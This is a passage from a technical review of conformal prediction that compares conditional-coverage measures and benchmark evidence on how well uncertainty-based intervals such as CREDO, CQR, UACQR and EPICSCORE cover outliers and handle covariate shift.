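Searching and measuring on the same data makes worst-slab coverage look worse than it is, because the search favors slabs where coverage is low by chance. Braun and colleagues simulated perfect conditional coverage and found that the measured value fell further below the target as the number of features grew. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* compares this biased version with one that measures coverage on held-out data. The held-out values were much higher and often close to the target, but the paper warns that they may hide local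 failures, so it relies mainly on the biased version. On its nine data sets, the biased worst-slab coverage of CQR ranges from 0.64 to 0.88 against a target of 0.90, but these values alone don't show how much of the shortfall comes from the search.

### Measures that use the interval width

Size-stratified coverage groups the test points by the size of their prediction sets. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) uses it for sets of classes. For intervals, the groups are ranges of widths, and the violation is the largest gap in any group:

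SSCV = max_j |C_j − (1 − α)|.

This avoids having to cluster the features, which is useful for images, and the EPICSCORE image experiment measures coverage this way.

A related approach computes the correlation between the interval width V and a coverage indicator Z, which is 1 if the interval contains the response and 0 if not:

R = Cov(Z, V) / √(Var(Z) · Var(V)).

If coverage is 90% at every input, it is also 90% at every width, so the correlation between coverage and width is zero apart from chance. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is an alternative to this correlation that also detects non-linear dependence.

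These measures can give a better score to the method that covers fewer outliers. In the earlier example where outliers have errors three times as large, constant-width intervals cover 45% of outliers. All widths are equal, so there is only one group, its coverage is 90%, and the violation is zero. Intervals 1.5 times as wide on outliers cover 61% of them. The wide intervals go to all the outliers and no other points, so the violation is 0.29 and the correlation is about −0.22.

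Size-based measures can detect a method that widens its intervals for outliers but not enough, though they miss one that doesn't widen them at all. On real data, the widest intervals may also belong mostly to noisy but common inputs, which would make poor coverage on outliers harder to detect.

### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u and a response y, it is

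(u − l) + (2/α)·max(l − y, 0) + (2/α)·max(y − u, 0).

With α = 0.1, missing the response by one unit adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. The expected score is lowest when l and u are the true 5% and 95% quantiles at the given input. Cabezas and colleagues therefore use a scaled version of the mean score as a proxy for conditional coverage in the CREDO experiments.

The score responds to outliers more strongly than their numbers suggest, because the penalty grows with the size of the miss. The following values are for the example with errors three times as large on outliers:

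| σ on outliers | Outlier coverage | Mean interval score | Outliers' share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant width) | 45% | 5.15 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 4.83 | 19% |
| 3 (correct) | 90% | 4.54 | 14% |

The three methods have almost the same average width, but the interval score ranks them correctly. However, improvements elsewhere can offset poor outlier coverage. Cutting the score on typical points by about 16% would make up the 0.62 gap between the first and last rows.

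The score also has no target value. A mean score of 4.83 is worse than 4.54 on the same data, but neither number shows whether the intervals cover 90% of any group.

### Training a classifier to predict misses

Braun and colleagues test for uneven coverage by trying to predict which intervals will miss. If the intervals have conditional coverage, the features don't help with this prediction, and the best forecast is a 90% chance of coverage at every input. If a classifier forecasts misses better than this constant, coverage must be uneven.

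Their measure is the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). It has four steps.

1. For each test point, record Z = 1 if the interval contains the response and Z = 0 if not.
2. Split the test points into, say, five parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to predict Z from the features.
3. Let h(x) be the classifier's predicted probability of coverage. Compute its loss on the part it was not trained on, and the loss of always predicting 1 − α.
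4. Average the difference:

ERT = (1/m) · Σ [ℓ(1 − α, Z_i) − ℓ(h(X_i), Z_i)], summed over the m test points.

The loss ℓ determines what the result estimates. With the squared error, (Z − p)², the result is L2-ERT, which estimates the average squared deviation of conditional coverage from the target. With the loss sgn(p − (1 − α))·(1 − α − Z), the result is L1-ERT, which estimates the average absolute deviation. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the average absolute deviation CCAD. On synthetic data, the paper estimates it without a classifier by drawing 1,000 responses at each test input.

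L1-ERT scores a classifier's prediction of whether coverage at each point is below or above 90%. If the classifier predicts less than 90%, a miss scores 0.9 and a covered response scores −0.1. If it predicts more than 90%, a covered response scores 0.1 and a miss scores −0.9. For example, if the classifier flags 100 points as undercovered and the intervals cover 60 of them, the total score is 40 × 0.9 − 60 × 0.1 = 30, or 0.30 per point, which equals the shortfall between 90% and 60% coverage. L1-ERT is easier to estimate than L2-ERT because the classifier only has to predict which side of 90% the coverage is on.

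An imperfect classifier scores lower than a perfect one, so apart from sampling error the estimate is a lower bound on the true unevenness. How close it comes to the true value depends on the classifier. On eight real data sets, Braun and colleagues compared each classifier's L1-ERT with the largest value from any of them. On average, LightGBM, a fast method that combines many decision trees, reached 69% of that maximum, and averaging within k-means clusters reached 34%.

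### The simulated comparison

Braun and colleagues compared the measures on simulated data with eight features, each uniform between −1 and 1. The response is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 + |x₁| + x₁², so it depends only on the first feature. One set of intervals has constant width, with a threshold set on 3,000 calibration points. The other uses the true quantiles, so it has perfect conditional coverage. The target coverage is 90%, and the test set has 1,500 points.

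Direct calculation shows that the constant-width intervals have uneven coverage. Their margin of about 2.4 gives nearly 100% coverage at x₁ = 0 and about 66% at the edges. Coverage is below the target for about 40% of points.

| Measure | Value if coverage is even | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-ERT | 0 | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| L2-ERT | 0 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Coverage gap | 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
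| Feature-stratified coverage | 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Size-stratified violation | 0 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Correlation with width | 0 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| HSIC | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

L1-ERT detected most of the true average deviation for the constant-width intervals, which is 0.098. Worst-slab coverage was 0.790 for intervals that are correct everywhere, which is a false alarm. The cluster measures hardly changed between the two cases, because clusters in eight dimensions mix high and low values of the one feature that matters. The three width-based measures did not detect any problem with the constant-width intervals.

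Braun and colleagues also tested a measure that groups points by their response, and it raised a false alarm too, because even ideal intervals miss the most extreme responses.

This comparison is strong evidence that ERT detects broad unevenness better than the older measures. It is weaker evidence about outliers because the features are uniform, so no region is sparse, and the failure affects 40% of points instead of 5%.

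A second simulation is closer to the outlier case. The noise is three times as large in ten narrow strips of the first feature, each holding 2% of the points. By calculation, constant-width intervals cover about 57% of the points in the strips and 98% elsewhere. With 3,000 test points, or about 60 per strip, LightGBM tracked the drops in coverage, but the cluster method did not. So LightGBM can find small groups, at least when a single feature defines them and there are many misses to learn from, although the strips together still hold 20% of the points.

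### What a small group adds to an average

In the main example, coverage on outliers is 30 percentage points below the target. Outliers make up 5% of points, so they add 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 to the average absolute deviation. Typical points are slightly overcovered and add another 0.015, for a total of 0.030.

Mild unevenness across the whole population can give the same average, for example when half of all points have 87% coverage and half have 93%, with outliers in both halves.

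| | 5% of points at 60% | Half at 87%, half at 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute deviation (L1) | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Average squared deviation (L2) | 0.0047 | 0.0009 |
| Share of points below target | 5% | 50% |
| Average shortfall among those points | 0.30 | 0.03 |

L1-ERT can't distinguish these cases. L2-ERT can, because squaring gives large deviations more weight, but it needs more data to estimate.

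Braun and colleagues also split ERT into overcoverage and undercoverage parts. When they tested intervals that cover 90% everywhere against a target of 80%, the overcoverage part was about 0.10 and the undercoverage part was about zero. For L1-ERT, the two parts must be equal when overall coverage is on target, so the split adds little. The squared version does separate them. In the main example, outliers account for 0.0045 of its total of 0.0047.

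### Conformal Prediction Assessment

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* also trains a classifier on the coverage indicator, but it uses the predicted probabilities directly. If η̂(x) is the estimated coverage at x, its Conditional Validity Index (CVI) is

CVI = (1/m) · Σ |η̂(X_i) − (1 − α)|.

The method uses cross-validation to choose among several types of classifier and adjusts the chosen classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies. It also reports the share of points below the target and their average shortfall (the last two rows of the table above). A plot of all the estimated coverages in increasing order shows the same information and is more useful for outliers than any average. In the main example, the curve would start at 60%, jump to 91.6% after the first 5% of points, and stay flat.

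These outputs depend on the classifier finding the outliers. If it predicts 90% coverage for everyone, the curve is flat at the target. Checking its probabilities against observed frequencies does not reveal the problem, because they are still correct on average. On nine real data sets, the estimated and observed coverage typically differed by less than 0.01 on average, but the check used ten equal bins, each twice the size of a 5% group.

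CVI can also be too high. Unlike ERT, it does not score the classifier's predictions against held-out outcomes, and the selection algorithm computes it on the same points that trained the classifier. If the intervals had exactly 90% coverage everywhere but the classifier's estimates varied around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.03, CVI would be about 0.024, close to the 0.030 in the main example.

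A similar upward bias in every score does less harm when the scores are used to compare methods. The paper ranks nine interval methods in four simulated settings, and the rank correlation with the true ranking is between 0.78 and 0.90. This correlation gives more weight to pairs of methods that differ a lot. Logistic regression was a poor choice of classifier in the non-linear setting because it could not represent the regions where coverage was low.

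The paper recommends at least 400 evaluation points, based on how well the method ranked intervals in a simulation with varying noise. That is a small sample for detecting failure on outliers. In the main example, 400 points include about 20 outliers, of which the intervals miss about 8, compared with 2 if coverage on outliers were 90%.

In the paper's real-data example, on hourly bike rentals, estimated coverage of constant-width intervals fell below 60% at rush hour on warm days. Rush hours are common in the data, so the low coverage comes from noisy demand rather than rarity.

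### Which measures add to an outlier count

The main example has 75 outliers among its 1,500 test points. If their true coverage were 90%, the standard error of measured outlier coverage would be 0.035. The shortfall of 0.30 is nearly nine times that, so counting how many outliers are covered easily detects the failure if the labels are right. L1-ERT would be at most about 0.030, even with a perfect classifier. That is only about three times the noise, since L1-ERT varied by about 0.009 between repetitions in the simulated comparison when coverage was even.

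Labelling errors shrink the measured shortfall in coverage. If only half of the points labelled as outliers are true outliers, the shortfall is 0.14, still about four standard errors. If only a fifth are, it is 0.047, or 1.4 standard errors, and a good classifier could detect the failure better.

ERT and *Conformal Prediction Assessment* are therefore the best complements to a direct count, because they can find badly covered points that the labelling rule misses. Giving the classifier each point's distance to the training data as an extra feature could help it learn that isolated points have low coverage, even if they have nothing else in common. The test remains valid because that distance depends only on the features, and conditional coverage requires 90% coverage at every distance.

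The interval score is useful for comparing methods on the same data, especially when computed separately for the labelled outliers. Cluster gaps, worst-slab coverage and the width-based measures can't replace counting how many outliers the intervals miss. Poor values, after correction for chance, show where to look for problems, but the intervals can miss most of the outliers even when the values are good.

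## Do uncertainty-based intervals cover outliers better in experiments?

Uncertainty-based intervals usually cover outliers better, by a few percentage points. The most direct evidence is the CREDO benchmark, in which Cabezas and colleagues compared two versions of CREDO with five other methods on twelve data sets, with a 90% coverage target and 30 random splits. Because some of the outlier labels are wrong, the gaps between methods may be larger on true outliers than on the labelled ones.

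Every method covered 89% to 92% of all test points on every data set, so the methods differ in which points they miss. The table gives the ratio of interval length on outliers to interval length on central points, and the coverage on outliers. "CREDO" here is the version that trims the same share of draws at every input.

| Data set | Rows | Ratio: CREDO | Ratio: CQR | Ratio: UACQR-S | Ratio: EPICSCORE | Coverage: CREDO | Coverage: CQR | Coverage: UACQR-S | Coverage: EPICSCORE |
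|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| concrete | 1,030 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| airfoil | 1,503 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| winewhite | 1,599 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| star | 2,161 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| winered | 4,898 | 1.24 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
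| cycle | 9,568 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| electric | 10,000 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| meps19 | 15,781 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| superconductivity | 21,263 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| homes | 21,613 | 1.64 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.50 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| protein | 45,730 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
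| wave energy | 54,000 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| **Mean** | | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.872 |

(The standard red-wine file has 1,599 rows and the white-wine file 4,898, so the paper has probably swapped the two names.)

### How large the gain is

On average, CREDO covers 89.8% of the labelled outliers and CQR covers 86.3%. UACQR-S and EPICSCORE fall in between. CREDO's coverage is within two percentage points of the target on eleven of the twelve data sets, and CQR's is on four.

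CREDO's coverage is higher than CQR's on eleven data sets. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 0.6% of the time. If we generously treat the data sets as a random sample of regression problems, the 95% interval for the average gain is roughly one to six points.

The gain in outlier coverage comes mostly from the smaller data sets. It averages 5.7 points on the six with fewer than 10,000 rows and 1.3 points on the six larger ones. Star and winered gain nine points each. For star, that exceeds the six-point margin of error that would apply if the same rows were outliers in every split. Protein, meps19 and wave energy gain one point each, which is within rounding and sampling error. On electric, CREDO lowers outlier coverage from 91% to 88%.

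### Do longer intervals explain it?

Cabezas and colleagues take these results to confirm that widening the intervals on outliers improves coverage there. Across the twelve data sets, the change in ratio from CQR to CREDO has a correlation of 0.56 with the change in coverage. But with only twelve points, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about zero to 0.86, and leaving out winered lowers the correlation to 0.37.

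The explanation fits some data sets better than others. On wave energy, the ratio rises from 1.16 to 1.25, but coverage rises only from 85% to 86%. On superconductivity, the ratio falls from 1.14 to 1.10, but coverage rises from 87% to 92%.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra width could account for the average gain in coverage. It assumes that errors on outliers follow a bell curve, that both models make errors of the same size there, and that both methods give central points intervals of the same length. On winered, CQR's 82% coverage then corresponds to a margin of 1.34 standard deviations. CREDO's ratio is 1.41 times as high, so its margin would be 1.89 standard deviations, which would cover 94% of outliers, compared with the 91% observed. Over all twelve data sets, the predicted average coverage is 90.2% and the observed average is 89.8%. The prediction is typically off by 2.4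 points on a single data set.

The calculation fails badly on superconductivity, where it predicts 86% coverage instead of 92%. For CREDO to reach 92% there with errors of the same size, its intervals would have to be about 16% longer than CQR's on outliers and 20% longer on central points. That is possible, but readers can't check it because Cabezas and colleagues report length ratios and no mean lengths.

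Part of the effect also comes from CREDO correcting a fault in CQR. On six of the twelve data sets, CQR's ratio is below 1, meaning that it gives outliers shorter intervals than central points. On the concrete data set they are 17% shorter. Constant-width intervals have a ratio of exactly 1, so even they would be wider for outliers, relative to central points, than CQR's intervals on these six data sets. The clearest case is the star data set, where CREDO's ratio is 0.99. It barely distinguishes outliers from central points there, but still covers nine percentage points more of the outliers than CQR does.

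The benchmark has no constant-width method, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on such data sets requires an estimate of uncertainty. Cabezas and colleagues included one in the separate EPICSCORE experiments. On the star data set, it had the lowest (best) interval score of the six methods that started from a point prediction, and dividing the error by a residual model's estimate made the score 23% worse.

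### The base models differ

The larger problem with the comparison is that CREDO and the other methods start from different predictions. CREDO gets its quantiles from a neural network with dropout, while CQR, CQR-r, both UACQR versions and EPICSCORE start from CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. Any difference between CREDO and CQR therefore combines the effect of the envelope with the effect of using a network instead of trees.

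Changing the model can change outlier coverage a lot, and a worse model can increase it. In the earlier example, outliers have errors three times as large as typical points, and constant-width intervals with a margin of 1.77 cover 45% of outliers. Suppose we replace the model with one that is just as bad on outliers but makes errors twice as large on typical points. Calibration then increases the margin to 3.37, and coverage on outliers rises to 74%. The length ratio is 1 in both cases. Coverage rises because the intervals are almost twice as long for every point, even though the second model is no better at identifying outliers.

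Something similar may have happened in the benchmark. The interval score, which penalises both length and misses, is worse for constant-trimming CREDO than for CQR on seven of the twelve data sets, including cycle (19% worse), superconductivity (14%), and airfoil and homes (8% each). Outlier coverage is higher on all seven. On electric, the score is 16% better and outlier coverage is lower. A worse score can come from longer intervals or from larger misses, and we would need the mean lengths to tell which.

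The trees may also have been at a disadvantage on the small data sets. Each CatBoost model has 1,000 trees of depth 6, and on concrete it trains on 577 rows. If it overfits, its estimated quantiles will be too close together around the few training points in sparse regions, which would produce the short outlier intervals seen in the table. Those intervals would still fail to account for epistemic uncertainty, but a better-tuned model might fix this without an envelope.

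UACQR-P partly avoids the confusion. It uses the same trimmed envelope as CREDO, taking its interval ends from the sorted estimates of 1,000 CatBoost models. UACQR-P calibrates how much to trim, whereas CREDO fixes the trimming and adds a constant margin. UACQR-P covers 87.8% of the outliers on average.

| Base model | CQR correction only | Trimmed envelope |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 86.3% (CQR) | 87.8% (UACQR-P, nearest equivalent) |
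| Dropout network | not reported | 89.8% (CREDO) |

So about 1.5 of the 3.5 points appear when the base model stays the same. The other two could come from the network, the different calibration, or dropout being a better source of disagreement than an ensemble of trees.

The missing experiment is CQR on CREDO's own network. It would take little extra compute, since the 1,000 dropout passes already exist and the median of each endpoint would serve as the estimated quantile. Running CREDO's exact procedure on the 1,000 CatBoost models would complete the comparison for CatBoost. If CQR on the network covered 89% of outliers, the envelope would explain little of the improvement in outlier coverage. If it covered 86%, the paper's explanation would be close to right.

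### What the scarcity score adds

The benchmark isolates the effect of adaptive trimming by comparing two versions of CREDO that use the same kind of network and differ only in whether the trimming adapts to scarcity. Adapting hardly changes the results on outliers. The adaptive version has a mean ratio of 1.153 and a mean outlier coverage of 89.5%, compared with 1.146 and 89.8% for the constant version. On wave energy, the adaptive version covers 84% of outliers, two percentage points fewer than the constant version.

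Using the scarcity score gives a better interval score on all twelve data sets, probably because it trims more where data are dense. At least with outliers labelled this way, it seems to work mainly by shortening the intervals of ordinary points.

Cabezas and colleagues also measured the share of each envelope's width that their decomposition attributes to epistemic uncertainty, and compared the labelled outliers with the 10% most central points. The share was higher on outliers for most data sets, and clearly so on six of the twelve. Four of those six have fewer than 10,000 rows. This support is weaker than it looks because they used the adaptive version, which by design keeps more of the extreme draws at isolated points. The comparison needs repeating with constant trimming to show much about the network's epistemic uncertainty.

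### UACQR on real data

Rossellini and colleagues tested UACQR on six tabular and three image data sets, using quantile forests as the base model and 20 random splits. They did not measure coverage on outliers. Their main measure was the interval score, on which UACQR-P beat CQR by 1% to 9% on seven of the nine data sets. UACQR-S was within 2% of CQR on all nine.

They attribute the small gains from UACQR-S to base models that often cover close to 90% of points before any conformal step, which leaves almost no correction to scale.

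UACQR-P's intervals were shorter than CQR's on eight of the nine data sets, by 20% on bike rentals and 16% on house prices, at the same overall coverage. Intervals that are shorter on average can cover rare points better or worse, so these results don't show whether UACQR-P covers outliers better.

Changing the base model can reverse the ranking of two methods. On the concrete and homes data sets, UACQR-P's interval score was about 5% better than CQR's with quantile forests in this paper. With CatBoost in the CREDO benchmark, it was 43% worse on concrete and 4% worse on homes. Over the whole CREDO benchmark, UACQR-P had a better interval score than CQR on only two of twelve data sets. We can therefore learn little about either the method or the base model from a comparison that changes both.

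### EPICSCORE on real data

The EPICSCORE paper compares methods on 13 data sets over 50 random splits. When applied to CQR's score, the best version of EPICSCORE (a neural network that models that score as a mixture of bell curves) had a lower interval score than plain CQR on 11 of the data sets. The improvement was 24% on wave energy and 20% on electric.

These gains are probably due in large part to a weak base model. An undertrained model leaves large errors that a second model can predict, which exaggerates the benefit of any method that learns where the errors are. Cabezas and colleagues trained CatBoost with at most 1,000 trees and a learning rate of 0.001, which is very low for that number of trees. CQR's interval score in their experiments was 39.2 on cycle and 20.5 on airfoil, compared with 15.3 and 10.5 in the later CREDO benchmark, which let the software choose the learning rate.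 The CREDO benchmark also trained on 56% of the rows instead of 40%, but that could hardly explain a twofold difference. With the better-fitted trees, EPICSCORE still beat CQR on all twelve data sets, but by no more than about 5%.

The only figures for EPICSCORE's coverage of outliers in regression come from the CREDO benchmark, where its coverage is 0.8 points higher than CQR's. That benchmark was a hard test for EPICSCORE because it has to fit its Bayesian model on part of the calibration set, and the whole calibration set for the concrete dataset has 247 rows. The EPICSCORE paper's own experiments used 40% of the rows for calibration, compared with 24% in the CREDO benchmark.

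The other test that concerns outliers uses the CIFAR-100 photographs, with a coverage target of 80%. It compares EPICSCORE with Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS), which adds classes in order of estimated probability until their total passes a threshold. Cabezas and colleagues report size-stratified coverage (here the lowest coverage of any set-size group, averaged over ten runs) of 0.734 for EPICSCORE and 0.553 for APS.

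This improvement is large and well outside the error margins of 0.014 and 0.036. But the measure does not show which size was worst, and the images in that group are not necessarily the isolated ones.

On the 150 most isolated images, EPICSCORE's sets were larger and more varied than those of APS, which never exceeded 20 classes. In one published example, an image of a willow tree, the APS set has 14 classes and leaves out "willow tree", while the EPICSCORE set has 35 and includes it.

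In their June 2025 revision of the preprint, Cabezas and colleagues report only set sizes for the isolated images. Counting how often those 150 sets contain the right class would take one line of code. Over ten runs, the standard error would be about 0.01 if the runs were independent, small enough to detect a coverage shortfall of a few percentage points.

### A reactor-physics test

*Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne, 2026) is an example where the uncertainty estimate is good in one region and poor in another. It uses neural networks to predict how readily neutrons react with each material in a nuclear fuel pin. The quantity of interest is a shielding ratio. When a material absorbs neutrons strongly at some energy, it uses them up and shields itself, so it reacts less than its bulk properties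 suggest and the ratio falls below 1. Most ratios in the data are close to 1.

The data came from 10,000 physics simulations of fuel with different compositions, each giving 2,880 ratios. Nichols and colleagues left the trained prediction network unchanged and added two more networks, one to estimate its error, δ, and one to estimate the random noise in the simulation, σ. The score is the absolute error divided by √(δ² + σ²), so it combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, much as the variance formula suggests. They repeated this for five prediction networks, with average errors between about 0.1% and 1%.

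With one threshold for all ratios, both the plain and the normalised intervals covered too many of the weakly shielded ratios and too few of the strongly shielded ones. Dividing by the uncertainty narrowed this gap, more so for the less accurate prediction networks than for the most accurate one. This held for coverage targets of 95% and 99%.

Nichols and colleagues' calibration check of their uncertainty estimates suggests a reason. They divided each error by its estimated size, which should give values with a standard deviation of 1. For the least accurate network, the standard deviation was 1.03 where model error dominated and 0.93 where simulation noise dominated, so the estimate was nearly proportional to the true error in both regions. For the most accurate network, the standard deviations were 1.02 and 0.43. The simulation software overestimates its own noise, and this excess makes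 up most of the estimate once the network's errors are small.

A single threshold can cover too few of the ratios where model error dominates. In the most accurate network, noise dominates for 95.4% of the ratios, so those ratios set the threshold. If the scaled errors followed bell curves, a 95% target would give a threshold of about 0.91, which covers 97% of the noise-dominated ratios and about 63% of the rest. The same calculation for the least accurate network gives 94% coverage where model error dominates. Nichols and colleagues do not report how closely the regions of large model error and strong shielding overlap, so this is only a plausible explanation for the pattern they found.

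Setting a separate threshold for each range of predicted shielding evened out the coverage of both plain and normalised intervals. The uncertainty estimate then mainly shortened the intervals. For the least accurate network at a 99% target, it reduced the mean width from 0.099 to 0.041.

It also made the worst misses smaller, though not always. In that same case, the largest miss fell from 18.3 to 2.6 times the interval's half-width, but for the most accurate network it rose from 83 to 86 times.

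The strongly shielded ratios are outliers in a slightly different sense from the one used so far, because their outputs are unusual but their inputs are not. The compositions were spread evenly over their range, and every simulation contains both strongly and weakly shielded ratios. The study is still informative, because the mechanism that leaves a region undercovered also affects a mansion.

### What the simulated examples show

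All three methods have a one-dimensional example in which intervals widen where the data are sparse, but only the UACQR example includes coverage results.

In each of 150 repetitions, Rossellini and colleagues drew 100 points with a feature X between 0 and 1. Only about 5% of points fall below 0.1. The mean response is sin(X⁻³), which oscillates faster as X approaches 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of X². The base model was a deliberately overfitted neural network. CQR and CQR-r severely undercovered near X = 0 and overcovered elsewhere. Both versions of UACQR kept coverage close to 90% across the whole range, and their intervals were shorter over most of it.

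This experiment shows that disagreement between models can find a sparse, difficult region and that the resulting intervals can be wide enough. Two features of the set-up make this easier. First, the overfitting guarantees a large conformal correction for UACQR to redistribute, which the same researchers did not find with their real data. Second, the response near X = 0 oscillates but stays between −1 and 1 apart from a little noise, so an interval about 2 units long is always enough there. At X = 1, where noise is greatest, the ideal interval is 3.3 units long. When a model extrapolates to a mansion, its error has no such limit.

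In the first of the CREDO paper's three simulated data sets, only 1% of the points lie between −0.2 and 0.2, where the curve changes shape, and the noise is the same everywhere. CREDO's intervals widen in this gap and at the edges of the data, while CQR's stay much the same. Because the noise is constant, the widening can only come from epistemic uncertainty, so the plot shows that CREDO reacts to scarce data. In the second data set, the sparse region is also the noisiest, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 compared with 0.1 for the least noisy points. Intervals there should be wide even with unlimited data, so it is harder to attribute the extra width to CREDO's treatment of scarcity.

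Cabezas and colleagues show only the intervals in these examples, but they could have calculated coverage inside the gap because they know the true distribution at every point.

The simulated examples mostly use Bayesian regression trees, while the benchmark uses the dropout network. The trees have a proper posterior distribution but were too slow for the twelve real data sets. A plot of the trees' intervals widening in a gap in the data is therefore no evidence that the network's intervals do so too.

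## What happens when test points come from a different distribution?

When the test distribution changes, exchangeability fails, and both average coverage and coverage on outliers can fall because the threshold is still based on errors from the old distribution.

Suppose that mansions make up 5% of past sales and that the model's owner then starts valuing houses in a richer suburb. Suppose also that only the mix of houses changes, so that a house with given features still has the same distribution of prices. This is covariate shift. In the earlier example, where errors are three times as large on outliers, average coverage would change as follows:

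| Mansions among new houses | Constant width | 1.5 times as wide on mansions | 3 times as wide on mansions (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in calibration) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% | 85% | 90% |
| 50% | 69% | 76% | 90% |
| 100% | 45% | 61% | 90% |

Intervals with correct conditional coverage keep their average coverage under any covariate shift. The other two types already cover mansions poorly, and the shift lowers their average coverage by making mansions more common. The foreign farmhouse is a harder case because the relation between features and price may also change. If it does, even the coverage in the last column is no longer guaranteed.

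### Reweighting the calibration scores

Weighted conformal prediction corrects the threshold for a covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration score a weight that depends on how much more common its input has become:

w(x) = (density of x among test inputs) / (density of x among calibration inputs).

For a new input x, calibration score i gets the share

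p_i = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)),

and the new point's own share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the 1−α quantile of this weighted list. If all the weights are equal, the method reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

If mansions go from 5% to 50% of houses, the weight of a mansion is 0.50/0.05 = 10 and the weight of an ordinary house is 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. Among the ten calibration houses from before, suppose the one with an error of 47 thousand dollars is a mansion. For a new ordinary house, the nine ordinary calibration houses have 31% of the total weight, the mansion has 66% and the new house has 3%. The margin is the 90% quantile, which is 47 thousand dollars. A new mansion has 10/24.7, or 40%, of the total weight. That weight is at infinity, so the 90% quantile is infinite and the interval is the whole number line.

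The interval is finite only if the new point's share of the total weight is at most α. For 90% coverage, w(x) can be at most one ninth of the total weight of the calibration points. The weights average about 1 over the calibration distribution, so a finite interval requires about 90 calibration points for a new point with weight 10 and about 900 for one with weight 100.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the weighted intervals have at least 1−α average coverage on the new distribution if the ratio w is known up to a constant factor and the two distributions overlap, meaning that test points never fall where calibration points cannot. There is no general upper limit on coverage, since one heavily weighted score can make the threshold jump.

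The guarantee is still only an average, now over the new mix. In the 50% row of the table, with a large calibration set and constant-width intervals, weighting would raise the threshold from 1.77 to 3.85. Every interval would be more than twice as long, and coverage would be almost 100% on ordinary houses and 80% on mansions.

Weighting also makes the result depend on fewer points. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 190 for 1,000 calibration houses, 50 of them mansions. Coverage would then typically vary between about 86% and 94% from one calibration set to another, compared with 88% to 92% without weights.

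In practice, the ratio of the test input density to the calibration input density is unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from test inputs. If the classifier gives a probability p̂ that x is a test input, the weight is p̂/(1 − p̂). The method requires test inputs but not their responses.

They tested the method on the airfoil data set, which has five features. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the rows and calibrated on another quarter. They then created a shift by resampling the remaining rows with probabilities that depended on two of the features.

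| Intervals (90% target) | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Unweighted, no shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted, shifted | 82.2% |
| True weights, shifted | 90.8% |
| Estimated weights, shifted | 91.0% |

The result in the last row holds whether the weights come from logistic regression or random forests, although the forests sometimes produced much longer intervals. The forests also gave some points a probability of exactly 1, which makes their weights infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

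The design suits the method because the shifted test points are rows from the original data, which guarantees overlap and keeps the relation between features and response the same.

Estimated weights are least reliable for the rarest points. In an example from *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), the test distribution puts extra probability on one small region. If the region holds 0.1% of the calibration distribution and receives an extra 5% of the test distribution, its true weight is about 51. But a sample may contain test points from the region and no calibration points from it. In the paper's construction, this happens with probability at least 23%, and the fitting procedure then assigns the largest weight allowed, which is too high.

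### Shifts in engineering data

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) ran a much harder test in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, comparing 12 methods on seven data sets with a 95% target at three levels of difficulty. The easiest was a random split. In the soft shift, the test data were skewed towards one end of a physical variable's range but still overlapped the training data. In the hard shift, five data sets required extrapolation, for example to concrete older than any specimen in the training data. The other two had a change of regime, one with a new kind of engine fault and the other with an air-quality sensor that stayed in use into winter.

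With random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test points on every data set. Under the hard shift, the 11 methods that always return a finite interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in how these methods ranked. Coverage fell more when the model's prediction error grew more (rank correlation 0.74).

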